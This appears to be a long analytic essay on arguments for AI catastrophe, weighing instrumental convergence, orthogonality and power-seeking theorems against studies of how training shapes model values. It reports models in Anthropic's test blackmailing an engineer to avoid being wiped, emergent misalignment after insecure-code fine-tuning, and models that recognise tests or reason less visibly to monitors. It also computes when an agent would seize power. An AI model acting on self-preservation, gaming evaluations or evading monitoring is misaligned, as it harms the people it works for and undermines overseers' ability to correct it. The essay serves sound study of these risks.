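Häggström's maximiser keeps its goal because changing it would be a poor means of making paperclips. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires this. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). The usual argument for keeping goals relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent can abandon its goal without violating means-rationality, because it never neglects a goal while it has that goal.

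A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She has a button that preserves her goal, and if she doesn't press it on the first day, she will stop wanting a blue wall before the second day. She knows this and doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and leaves the wall half finished on the second, but by then she no longer has the goal of painting it.

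The critic thinks that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she keeps wanting it. Southan and his co-authors anticipated this objection. They reply that she fails only after she has lost the goal, so she never fails at a goal she has at the time. The critic answers that people are irrational in this sense when they don't take the necessary means to their goal, whether or not they still have the goal when they fail.

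The critic seems right about anyone whose goal is for the wall to be blue. Marian wants something to be true of the wall on the second day, and this doesn't depend on what she will want by then. Another participant in the discussion describes two kinds of agent that differ on exactly this point. Each adds up how good things will be over time, but they use different standards:

$$\sum_t V_0(s_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

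- $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$.
- $V_0$ is the agent's present way of valuing states of the world.
- $V_t$ is the way it will value them at time $t$.

An agent that maximises the expected sum of value over time, measured by its initial goal $V_0$, will usually protect that goal. If the agent instead measures value at each time by the goal it has then, $V_t$, it would want to change its goal immediately to something very easy. For example, it could make itself want the moon to stay in orbit and be satisfied without doing anything.

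Southan claims only that abandoning a goal isn't irrational. He says the argument isn't about any particular formula and doesn't predict what an AI will do. He accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and he finds it plausible that AI systems could keep their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. Even if abandoning a goal isn't irrational, the danger is much the same, because it requires only that capable systems usually keep their goals.

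In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives some reason to expect that such a system would keep its goals. Using decision theory, he finds that instrumental rationality makes an agent somewhat biased towards preserving its basic desires, even if they are chosen at random. Not every rational agent must preserve its desires, but the tendency is enough for a forecast.

Marian may be open to criticism even if she does nothing irrational at any one moment. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's view that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. Someone who puts off saving for retirement every month may have a decent excuse each time and still end up with no savings. Andreou isn't writing about AI, but if Tenenbaum is right, we have to judge Marian's two days together.

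### From moral truth to good behaviour

Philosophers also disagree about whether there can be something wrong with an end itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* uses the example of a madman with a mad end. On desire-based theories he ought to take the means to it, and on value-based theories he presumably ought not. If the value-based theories are right, a paperclip maximiser may have no good reason to make paperclips, however much it wants to. For this to protect people, four things would have to be true:

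1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone happens to want.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Knowing them would motivate it strongly enough to override its other goals.
4. They favour keeping humans alive.

Philosophers call the first claim moral realism, and the third is close to a strong form of moral internalism. Häggström calls the first three claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but admits that it would defeat most of his reply if it were true, so he thinks people should give it some probability.

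Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality. About 65% accepted or leaned towards realism, the claim that there are moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the claim about motivation. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably smaller. These percentages aren't probabilities that the claims are true, but they suggest that internalism is harder to defend than realism.

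The philosopher Peter Railton defends something like the second claim. As Dung describes his view, learning to respond to the morally important features of a situation depends on learning to respond to its other features, and vice versa. Railton cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. If he is right, a system might not easily become highly intelligent without also becoming sensitive to moral considerations, although he doesn't claim that this is the only way to build a highly intelligent system.

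In a summary of his article, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence that intelligence brings moral insight. Many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had little choice, and two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic supporters of Hitler.

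Dung puts most of his effort into the third claim. For the sake of argument, he grants strong internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is motivated to do it. He then considers people who understand morality very well but don't care about it, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives other people excellent advice. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but they deny that the professor is making real moral judgements. They would also have to deny that a superintelligence was judging sincerely if it said that killing is wrong while turning everyone into paperclips, but it would still be killing everyone.

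Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might not meet that condition. Even if it did, one of the stronger desires Bostrom had in mind could override its moral motivation.

A follower of Kant has a better answer than these internalists do. According to Müller and Cannon, Kant held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motivation to act on it. On this view, the uncaring professor lacks some rationality that a superintelligence would have. But the argument about AI concerns the abilities a system needs to gain power, and the Kantian would have to show that no system could have those abilities without also having the moral insight and motivation. Railton's evidence about psychopaths comes closest to showing this, but it is about human brains.

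The fourth claim gets less attention than it deserves. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, though they don't endorse that conclusion. Häggström points to a passage where Bostrom considers the possibility that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, meaning that only total pleasure minus suffering matters. A superintelligence that acted on this would convert as much matter as it could into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. It would replace us because human brains produce pleasure far less efficiently.

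Suppose someone gives the four claims probabilities of 60%, 90%, 30% and 70%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The chance that intelligence alone would make a superintelligence both good and safe for humans is then

$$0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \approx 11\%$$

The first three claims also have about a 5% chance of being true while the fourth is false. Intelligence would then make the system good, and people would still die. In the remaining 84% of cases, the system's behaviour depends on goals it got some other way. These probabilities are invented, but anyone who expects a superintelligence to become good by thinking should be willing to give their own.

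Bostrom suggested a compromise: if hedonistic utilitarianism turns out to be true, people could let a superintelligence turn almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium but keep the Milky Way for themselves. Häggström notes that people would have this choice only if they could still decide what the system valued. A system that had discovered the moral truth and cared about nothing else would aim to convert the Milky Way as well.

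## Checking how ability and values are related in trained systems

If intelligence alone doesn't make a system good, its behaviour depends on values it got some other way, and present AI systems get theirs from training. Developers first train a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, then adjust it with examples and rewards. The same adjustments shape both what the network can do and what it tends to favour, whereas the programmer set the paperclip planner's goal by adding or removing a minus sign. So ability and values could be correlated in practice even if the orthogonality thesis is true, because the thesis is only about what is possible.

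### Separating ability from training

To test whether ability changes values, researchers need to compare systems that differ in ability but had the same training in how to behave. To test whether that training changes values, they need to compare copies of one system that were given different versions of it but kept about the same ability.

The first comparison is rarely possible with released products, because a company's more capable models are usually also newer and have had more safety training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its safety training between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. If the later model behaves better, the cause could be its greater ability, the new training or both.

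Suppose a company could test all four combinations and got these invented rates of misbehaviour:

| | Old safety training | New safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 20% | 12% |
| Larger model | 20% | 2% |

The full table shows that greater ability had no effect on misbehaviour by itself but made the new training work better. Customers could miss this if the company released only the smaller model with the old training and the larger one with the new. They would see misbehaviour fall from 20% to 2% and might credit the larger model's greater intelligence. The result would help developers who know what to teach, but a more capable model might also learn mistakes in the training more thoroughly.

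### Absorbing values from human writing

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that knowledge and values can't be separated in any intelligence that has to cope with the real world. A 60-turn chess game with 30 possible moves a turn has about $30^{60}$, or $4 \times 10^{88}$, possible sequences. No computer could examine them all, and life offers far more possibilities than chess. An intelligent system therefore has to ignore nearly everything, and it uses its values to decide what deserves attention.

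On this account, language models solve the problem by considering only continuations that are plausible given what people have written. The writers' values affect what is plausible. A model asked to complete "Killing innocent people is" will probably produce something like "morally wrong" and will practically never produce "a type of motor sport". The paper concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they pick up human morality along with human knowledge. It adds that as models have become better at reasoning, they also seem to have become better at moral reasoning.

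The first half of this argument shows only that an intelligent system may need some values to direct its attention, and those values don't have to be human ones. Leela faces the same enormous number of chess sequences and handles them by learning which moves look promising. Which moves count as promising depends on a value, but that value is winning at chess. A paperclip maximiser would likewise need to be good at judging what matters for making paperclips.

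The second half is stronger because it is about systems that exist. The LessWrong post *will artificial superintelligence kill us* reports that Scott Aaronson considers a "practical" orthogonality thesis, which concerns the values that modern methods are likely to produce in systems trained on human-made content. A model first trained on human writing is much more likely to care about honesty, or about cats, than a mind picked at random.

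But people also write propaganda, fraudulent emails and speeches for villains, and a model that predicts text well must be able to continue those too. Which continuation is plausible depends on who seems to be speaking. Human writing therefore gives a model many sets of values to imitate, and later training has to favour one of them.

### Goals that merely fit the training

MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, expects training to produce something much less like human morality. It argues that a trained system ends up pursuing "unpredictable proxies" of whatever the training rewarded. Its main analogy is with evolution, which selected humans only for passing on their genes but left them with a mixture of desires, including a taste for sweet and fatty food. This taste led people to nutritious food until they became intelligent enough to invent junk food.

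MIRI distinguishes two ways developers can fail. They might choose the wrong target, for example by rewarding answers that users like when they want true answers. Or they might choose the right target and still get a system with a different goal. MIRI considers the second problem more fundamental, because developers can measure what a system does but have no dependable way to give it a particular goal or check that it has that goal.

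A related argument, in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, is that good behaviour leaves many details of a system's goal open. Imagine an assistant that learns from users' ratings. It might come to care about helping people, or only about getting high ratings, and the two goals nearly always recommend the same answer. If they differ in one case in 10,000 and the training includes 1,000 cases picked at random, the chance that none of them distinguishes the two goals is

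$$0.9999^{1{,}000} \approx 90\%$$

With 100,000 cases, the chance falls to about 0.005%. More training therefore helps a great deal, as long as the revealing cases can come up. Some can't. For example, an assistant that has no way to fake its ratings during training will never show there what it would do if it had one.

The comparison with evolution supports MIRI's view that a process can reward one thing and produce a desire for another, but it is a poor guide to how much an AI's desires will differ from what its training rewarded. No one directed evolution or checked its results, while developers can notice a bad tendency and train against it. Language models also start out with detailed information about what people want, whereas our ancestors knew nothing about genes. MIRI itself says the methods used to train AI are much less random than natural selection.

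### Understanding a value and acting on it

Both sides can accept that language models understand human values very well, but they disagree about how much this understanding affects what the models do. As with the cube-making AI, a system may do well in an ethics exam without acting on what it knows, so better moral reasoning is weak evidence of better values. In a test of moral reasoning, a model describes or judges a choice, and usually has nothing to gain by choosing badly.

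A scenario that Anthropic uses as a test shows that a model can correctly identify a moral problem and still go ahead with blackmail. An AI with access to a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the AI and that he is having an affair. Kutasov and colleagues quote the sort of reasoning that precedes blackmail. The model writes that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" and calls this an ethical grey area. It then reasons that it can't pursue the goal in its instructions if Kyle wipes it, so the stakes justify a threat.

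Kutasov and colleagues also found a gap between what models knew about the intended values and what they said about their own. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Afterwards, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

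Understanding does seem to help, though. Among the models trained on these documents, those with better recall of the constitution also tended to do better in the blackmail test. This may be partly because they had usually been trained on more of the documents, which also contained examples of good behaviour.

### Changing the training while ability stays about the same

Jan Betley and colleagues ran one of the best-known experiments of this kind, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. They took models that already behaved well and fine-tuned them, or trained them a little further, on a narrow set of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and harmful responses to general prompts. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, both capable models for their time.

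Two comparison groups help to explain why. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code requested as teaching material. So the flaws alone didn't cause the change. Perhaps an assistant that gives flawed code to someone who hasn't asked for it resembles a malicious character, and the training made the models more like that character in general.

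This result counts against the view that absorbing human morality makes a model safe, because training the models to write bad code probably didn't erase their knowledge of what people consider wrong. It also doesn't fit the view that values are independent settings, since changing one habit changed many others. These models' values seem to come in bundles, which they may well have learned from human writing, and training can switch a model from a good bundle to a bad one.

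Training can also improve behaviour without much effect on ability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents read the literature, proposed methods, and trained a model for about half an hour at a time on a single chip. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten while largely preserving the model's general ability. The methods also worked on tests the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, public benchmarks already existed for all ten behaviours, and a tendency nobody knows how to measure would be much harder to train away.

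Kutasov and colleagues studied which kind of training carries over to new situations. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples, then averaged how often it misbehaved across three fictional scenarios, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 15% |
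| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics and values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of this training | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About zero |

Thousands of examples of the right action in nearly the same situation reduced misbehaviour by only a third. The advice worked far better, even though it contained about 1/28 as much text as the largest set. It was also much less like the test, since the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks, whereas in the test the AI has to act.

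The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had drafted each answer and then rewritten it to fit the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the rate went back up to 19%. They think the advice works because a model learns from it why some actions are better than others.

Another drawback of training directly on scenarios like the test was that it lowered the test score without improving the results of broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have the training. A developer who saw only the blackmail score would have thought the two models were about equally safe.

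In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories were about blackmail. The benefit of the documents remained when they trained some models further with rewards for harmless behaviour.

Seven months later, another team at the same company gave a less encouraging account. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often carries over badly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because most of the methods in the table above also carried over badly or needed a lot of text. The advice was the exception that Kutasov and colleagues were looking for. They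 tested it on two older models in a handful of scenarios, and they say they have no systematic evidence about how such methods work as models become more capable. They also don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating.

These experiments show that values can change a great deal while ability changes little, so in present models ability doesn't determine values. They also give some support to the view that human writing matters, because the best results came from explanations and stories that people would also find instructive.

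### Changing the ability

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether larger models have more consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and repeated each question with the order reversed. From the answers they estimated how much each model valued each outcome, using the formula

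$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

- $p$ is the probability that the model chooses outcome $x$ over outcome $y$.
- $m_x$ and $m_y$ are the average values the model places on the two outcomes.
- $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the variances, which measure how much those values vary from one answer to the next.
- $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability, using the bell curve.

If $x$ is worth one unit more than $y$ and each has a variance of ½, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. A model's preferences are consistent when one set of values predicts nearly all of its choices.

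A simpler check is to look for cycles, such as a model preferring a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog, and a dog to a parrot. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes. The largest models did so in less than 1%.

This is good evidence that the larger models' answers follow a ranking, but not that the ranking is a good one, because reversing every preference would leave the number of cycles unchanged. Mazeika and colleagues report some disturbing rankings, including cases in which models valued themselves above humans. They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in new scenarios. So preferences were more consistent in larger models, but their content still depended on training.

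*Value Portrait* (2025) scores 44 models on a standard list of ten basic human values. Most scored highest on benevolence, security and self-direction. Within a model family, larger models had more distinct preferences, while smaller ones scored nearly the same on every value. Two OpenAI models trained to reason step by step, o1-mini and o3-mini, scored significantly higher on benevolence than the average of OpenAI's other models.

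These results don't establish that better reasoning makes models kinder. They rest on only two models, which differed from the others in their training as well as their reasoning. The scores also come from the models' answers to questions, not from what they did when being kind meant giving something up. Neither study held safety training fixed, so neither shows what ability does by itself.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at how models fail. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would make the same kind of error again and again, while an erratic one would fail differently each time. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

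$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It can rise even when a model becomes more reliable, as these invented figures show:

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
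| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Larger model | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 60% |
| Larger model, averaging six attempts | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 20% |

The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. Every model tested failed less coherently the longer it reasoned or acted. The effect of size was mixed. In one family of models, larger versions failed more coherently on easy questions and less coherently on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target before they could reliably follow it over many steps.

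Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a bad goal consistently. This is some evidence against MIRI's picture, but most of the tasks had a known right answer, so a wrong goal had little chance to show up in the results. Bias on a chemistry question probably means the model has misunderstood some chemistry. Hägele and colleagues also believe their tasks involved hardly any badly chosen rewards, and they worry that where developers do reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate as other errors disappeared.

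Averaging several attempts can also reduce incoherence, because it lowers variance and leaves bias unchanged, as the last row of the table illustrates. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this on science questions, but averaging is often impossible in real-world use, where a system can't, for example, take back an email and try again.

*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* test models on different kinds of task, which is why they seem to disagree about whether larger models are more coherent. Choosing between two outcomes, as in the first paper, takes a single letter, while fixing a program, as in the second, takes many steps, each of which can go wrong. A person can likewise have steady preferences about where to live and still make mistakes when buying a house.

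### Tests that a model can recognise

A more capable model may also be better at noticing that it is being tested. Take two models that both misbehave in 20% of cases when they think a situation is real, and never when they recognise a test. If the weaker one recognises 10% of tests and the stronger one recognises 90%, their measured rates are

$$0.9 \times 20\% = 18\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1 \times 20\% = 2\%$$

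The stronger model looks nine times as safe as the weaker one, but the two are equally dangerous in real use. Someone who plotted misbehaviour against ability would find a convincing but false link between intelligence and good values.

A model that recognizes a scenario as artificial can also look worse than it is. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude took the blackmail scenario for the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs usually do in such stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Both models that Kutasov and colleagues used had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so neither could have read about it during that training, but they could still have noticed that it was rather theatrical.

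Researchers can check the reasoning a model writes before it acts for signs that it recognized a scenario as fake, but this is becoming less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. So if a newer model never mentions that a scenario looks fake, that is weaker evidence that it was fooled than it would be for an older model. Lindsey's team is working on ways to directly inspect what happens inside the network.

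None of this means that present models are hiding bad values. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would probably trust the values Claude 3 Opus would reach on ideal reflection over those of a typical human, though it would be a close call. He is still very worried about future systems. When Anthropic found that Claude would blackmail a fictional employee in a test, it could change the training and test again. If a more capable model had passed because it recognized that the scenario was fictional, Anthropic would have had no reason to change anything.

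## Predicting what the system would choose to do

Developers who aren't sure what a system values may still be able to predict some of its choices. Bostrom describes three ways to do this. If the designers managed to give the system a particular goal, people can expect it to pursue that goal. If the system is a digital copy of a human brain, it may keep that person's motives. If nobody knows the system's goal, people can ask what would help it achieve almost any goal. The fourth premise, that many final goals would give a system reason to use its advantage against people, depends on this third method.

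### Goals that serve many other goals

Bostrom's list of instrumental goals has five items, each with exceptions.

| Instrumental goal | Why it would help | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can keep working on its final goal | A copy with the same goal could do the work instead |
| Keeping its final goals | A future self with other aims would work on other things | Others reward a visible change of goal |
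| Better thinking | Better decisions and more information make success more likely | Thinking has costs, and the agent may have good advisers |
| Better technology | The agent gets more out of the same materials and energy | Development costs more than it would return |
| Resources | Matter, energy and computing power are useful for nearly any project | Rivals already hold them, or the agent lacks the technology to use them |

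His best example of an exception is the sea squirt. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

Bostrom argues that even a system with a modest goal could have reason to keep acquiring resources. His example is an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Suppose it has made them and thinks there is a 1% chance that it got something wrong. A check that catches nine mistakes in ten reduces this to 0.1%, and a second check reduces it to 0.01%. If checking has no downside for the agent and it wants nothing else, it always has a reason to check again and to acquire more equipment for checking. But this reasoning holds only if checking has no downside. An agent that had to fight people for the equipment would be risking its 32 paperclips for a tiny gain in certainty.

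Even where the reasoning holds, it predicts what a system would want but not what the system would do. A system that wants more computing power might buy it, steal it, or write a program that needs less.

### Working out the choice

Bostrom says an agent calculating digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as it expected cooperation to produce more digits, and turn on them as soon as it no longer expected this.

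Let the outcome the agent likes best have a utility of 1 and a failed attempt to seize power a utility of 0. Cooperating gives the agent 0.8 for certain. If an attempt would succeed with probability $p$, its expected utility is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

so the agent seizes power only if $p$ is above 0.8. The figure of 0.8 doesn't mean that cooperating would give it 80% of the paperclips it could have. It means that the agent finds cooperating exactly as good as an 80% chance of getting everything.

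| Value of cooperating | $p$ = 0.3 | $p$ = 0.6 | $p$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Seizes power | Seizes power | Seizes power |
| 0.5 | Cooperates | Seizes power | Seizes power |
| 0.8 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Seizes power |
| 0.95 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Within each row, the agent's goal stays the same and its ability changes. In the third row, developers would see two generations of the system cooperate and the third turn against them, even though its values had not changed. Agents lower in a column are more satisfied with what they already have, so they need better odds before they will take the risk.

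The threshold can be extreme. Suppose a paperclip maximiser that values every paperclip equally would make $10^{12}$ by cooperating and $10^{18}$ by taking over. Cooperating is then worth only a millionth as much to it as taking over, so it will try to take over if its chance of success is better than one in a million. The agent that wants only 32 paperclips and is 99.99% sure it has them is far less dangerous, because it would need a chance better than 99.99%.

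Two further changes make the example more realistic. If failure leaves the agent with a utility of $f$ instead of 0, it seizes power when

$$p > \frac{0.8 - f}{1 - f}$$

If its operators would only restart it and carry on much as before, $f$ might be 0.5, and the threshold falls to 0.6. The agent might also care about the people it would harm. If $f$ is 0 and that harm takes 0.1 off the value of success, the threshold is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. If the harm takes off 0.2 or more, no chance of success is high enough. So a system with imperfect values would still leave people alone if its dislike of harming them outweighed what it would gain.

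### Random goals and wider options

All these results depend on numbers that nobody would know for a real system. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks what follows if we know nothing about an agent's final goals. He imagines a random process that gives every possible outcome a utility between 0 and 1. The process favours no outcome and rules out no goal, except that it practically never produces an agent that likes everything equally.

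An agent can make various outcomes more or less likely by acting in different ways. Each set of probabilities it could bring about is one of its prospects, and Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a larger set of prospects. Suppose one door leads to tea and another to a choice between tea and coffee. Half of all randomly generated agents prefer coffee and take the second door. The rest will end up with tea either way, so they pick a door at random. In total, 75% choose the door with more options.

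Some kinds of power attract every agent that prefers some outcomes to others. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent can give the one it likes best a 40% chance, with 30% for each of the others. With more money, it could raise the 40% to 60%. Any such agent does better with the money and would take at least a small risk to get it.

This gives some support to Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can still do nothing, and the world would then be roughly as it would have been if the agent had died, so surviving doesn't take away any prospects. Getting free information doesn't either, because the agent can ignore it.

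But most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover all of these choices and still predict what random agents will do. For example, there might be four possible outcomes and two kinds of power. One kind lets an agent rule out any single outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The other lets it give any single outcome a 1/2 chance, with 1/6 for each of the rest.

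| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule one out | Expected utility if it can favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent that is content with every outcome but one mainly wants protection from that outcome, while an agent that loves only one outcome wants help reaching it. No single ranking of these two kinds of power predicts both agents' choices, so forecasters need to know something about the agents' goals.

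Predicting what a system would choose to do requires knowing much less about what it wants if it could gain near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome almost for certain could both avoid what it hates and get what it loves. Nearly every agent would want such power, unless it already expected to do very well without it or the attempt would require it to give up too much. The prediction that a system would seek power is therefore strongest for one with a good chance of a decisive advantage, and weak for one with many rivals of similar strength.

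Wanting power for oneself also doesn't always mean wanting to take it from others. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings just by suggesting them. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

### Small biases in random desires

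Gallow finds only three biases in Sia, an imaginary superintelligence with random desires. She is somewhat more likely to preserve her desires, and she favours acts that leave less to chance and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, better technology, better thinking or more resources.

The bias against chance comes from averaging. If an act could lead to many different worlds, its expected utility averages over good and bad ones, so it is rarely the best or worst option available. The other bias appears in a game where Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and her desires are random, the first is her favourite one time in ten, so she waits 90% of the time.

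An option that leaves an agent more choices later can also be more dangerous. Gallow imagines an agent with random desires, Sia, who can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. Most of her possible plans begin with playing, so if she picks a complete plan and sticks to it, she is more likely to start by playing than by taking the safe option.

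He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone says either. Similarly, Sia might be very unlikely to exterminate humanity, even if it is more likely to do that than to take up gardening.

Tarsney and Gallow reach different results largely because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney's agents value an outcome equally whichever route they take to it. Gallow lets Sia care about the route, so calculating pi after destroying humanity and calculating pi without doing so are different outcomes, and random desires may favour either. Tarsney's assumption suits a paperclip maximiser, which values every paperclip equally however it was made, while Gallow's suits an agent that might care about keeping its promises or might dislike interruptions.

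Gallow also has a less comforting result, which is that if Sia has $n$ options, she has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance of picking any particular one. If she has four options and one is to disempower humanity, the chance that she picks it is at least one in eight. This bound depends heavily on how we divide up the options, since there might be four ways to disempower humanity or four thousand ways to leave it alone. Still, an argument can fail to show that catastrophe is likely without showing that it is unlikely. When someone in an online discussion suggested that most random agents would seek control early and use it later, Gallow replied that there are more such plans but that they leave more to chance, and that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

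### From useful to catastrophic

Forecasts about power often slip from what would be useful to a system to what it would do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

1. **Goal Realization.** Certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of final goals.
2. **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
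3. **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom asserts the first claim and says that it implies the second. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, thinks even the first needs more work, because Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

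Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he still wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In the decision above, he is like an agent with $p$ = 1 for whom the harm makes success worth less than what he already has. Humanity is in danger only if the third claim is true, so anyone arguing for the danger has to show that the system would lack scruples like his, or that the prize would be large enough to overcome them.

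A common way to fill this gap is to argue that developers will deploy misaligned systems. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. To be dangerous, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that disempowerment hardly counted in comparison. He also tested an example from Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

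Russell's example looks less plausible for a system that has learned from human writing. But the refusal is weak evidence about what such a system would do, because models in the blackmail tests have also explained what was wrong with blackmail and then blackmailed someone anyway.

### What Turner's theorem proves

Some researchers have tried to establish the point mathematically. The best-known result comes from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves between states that each give it a reward. One state is shutdown, which the agent can never leave. Turner and colleagues consider every way of rearranging the rewards among the states and ask how often the agent does best by going where it has more options.

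For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room with three states, where it can stay forever in whichever has the highest reward. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four states, counting shutdown as one. Shutdown gets the 3 in six of them, so a patient agent avoids shutdown in the other 18, or 75%. The theorem is much more general, but it uses the same kind of counting.

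One of Thorstad's three objections is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, and an agent could avoid shutdown without wanting to rule anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at others' expense, but they give little argument for it.

His second objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and the room has three, the best state is in Dreamland in 97% of arrangements. By the same counting, most agents would choose to count sheep forever, and developers could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. This seems absurd because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep are much alike. But then we can't predict much about what the agent will do from the number of states, which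 also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

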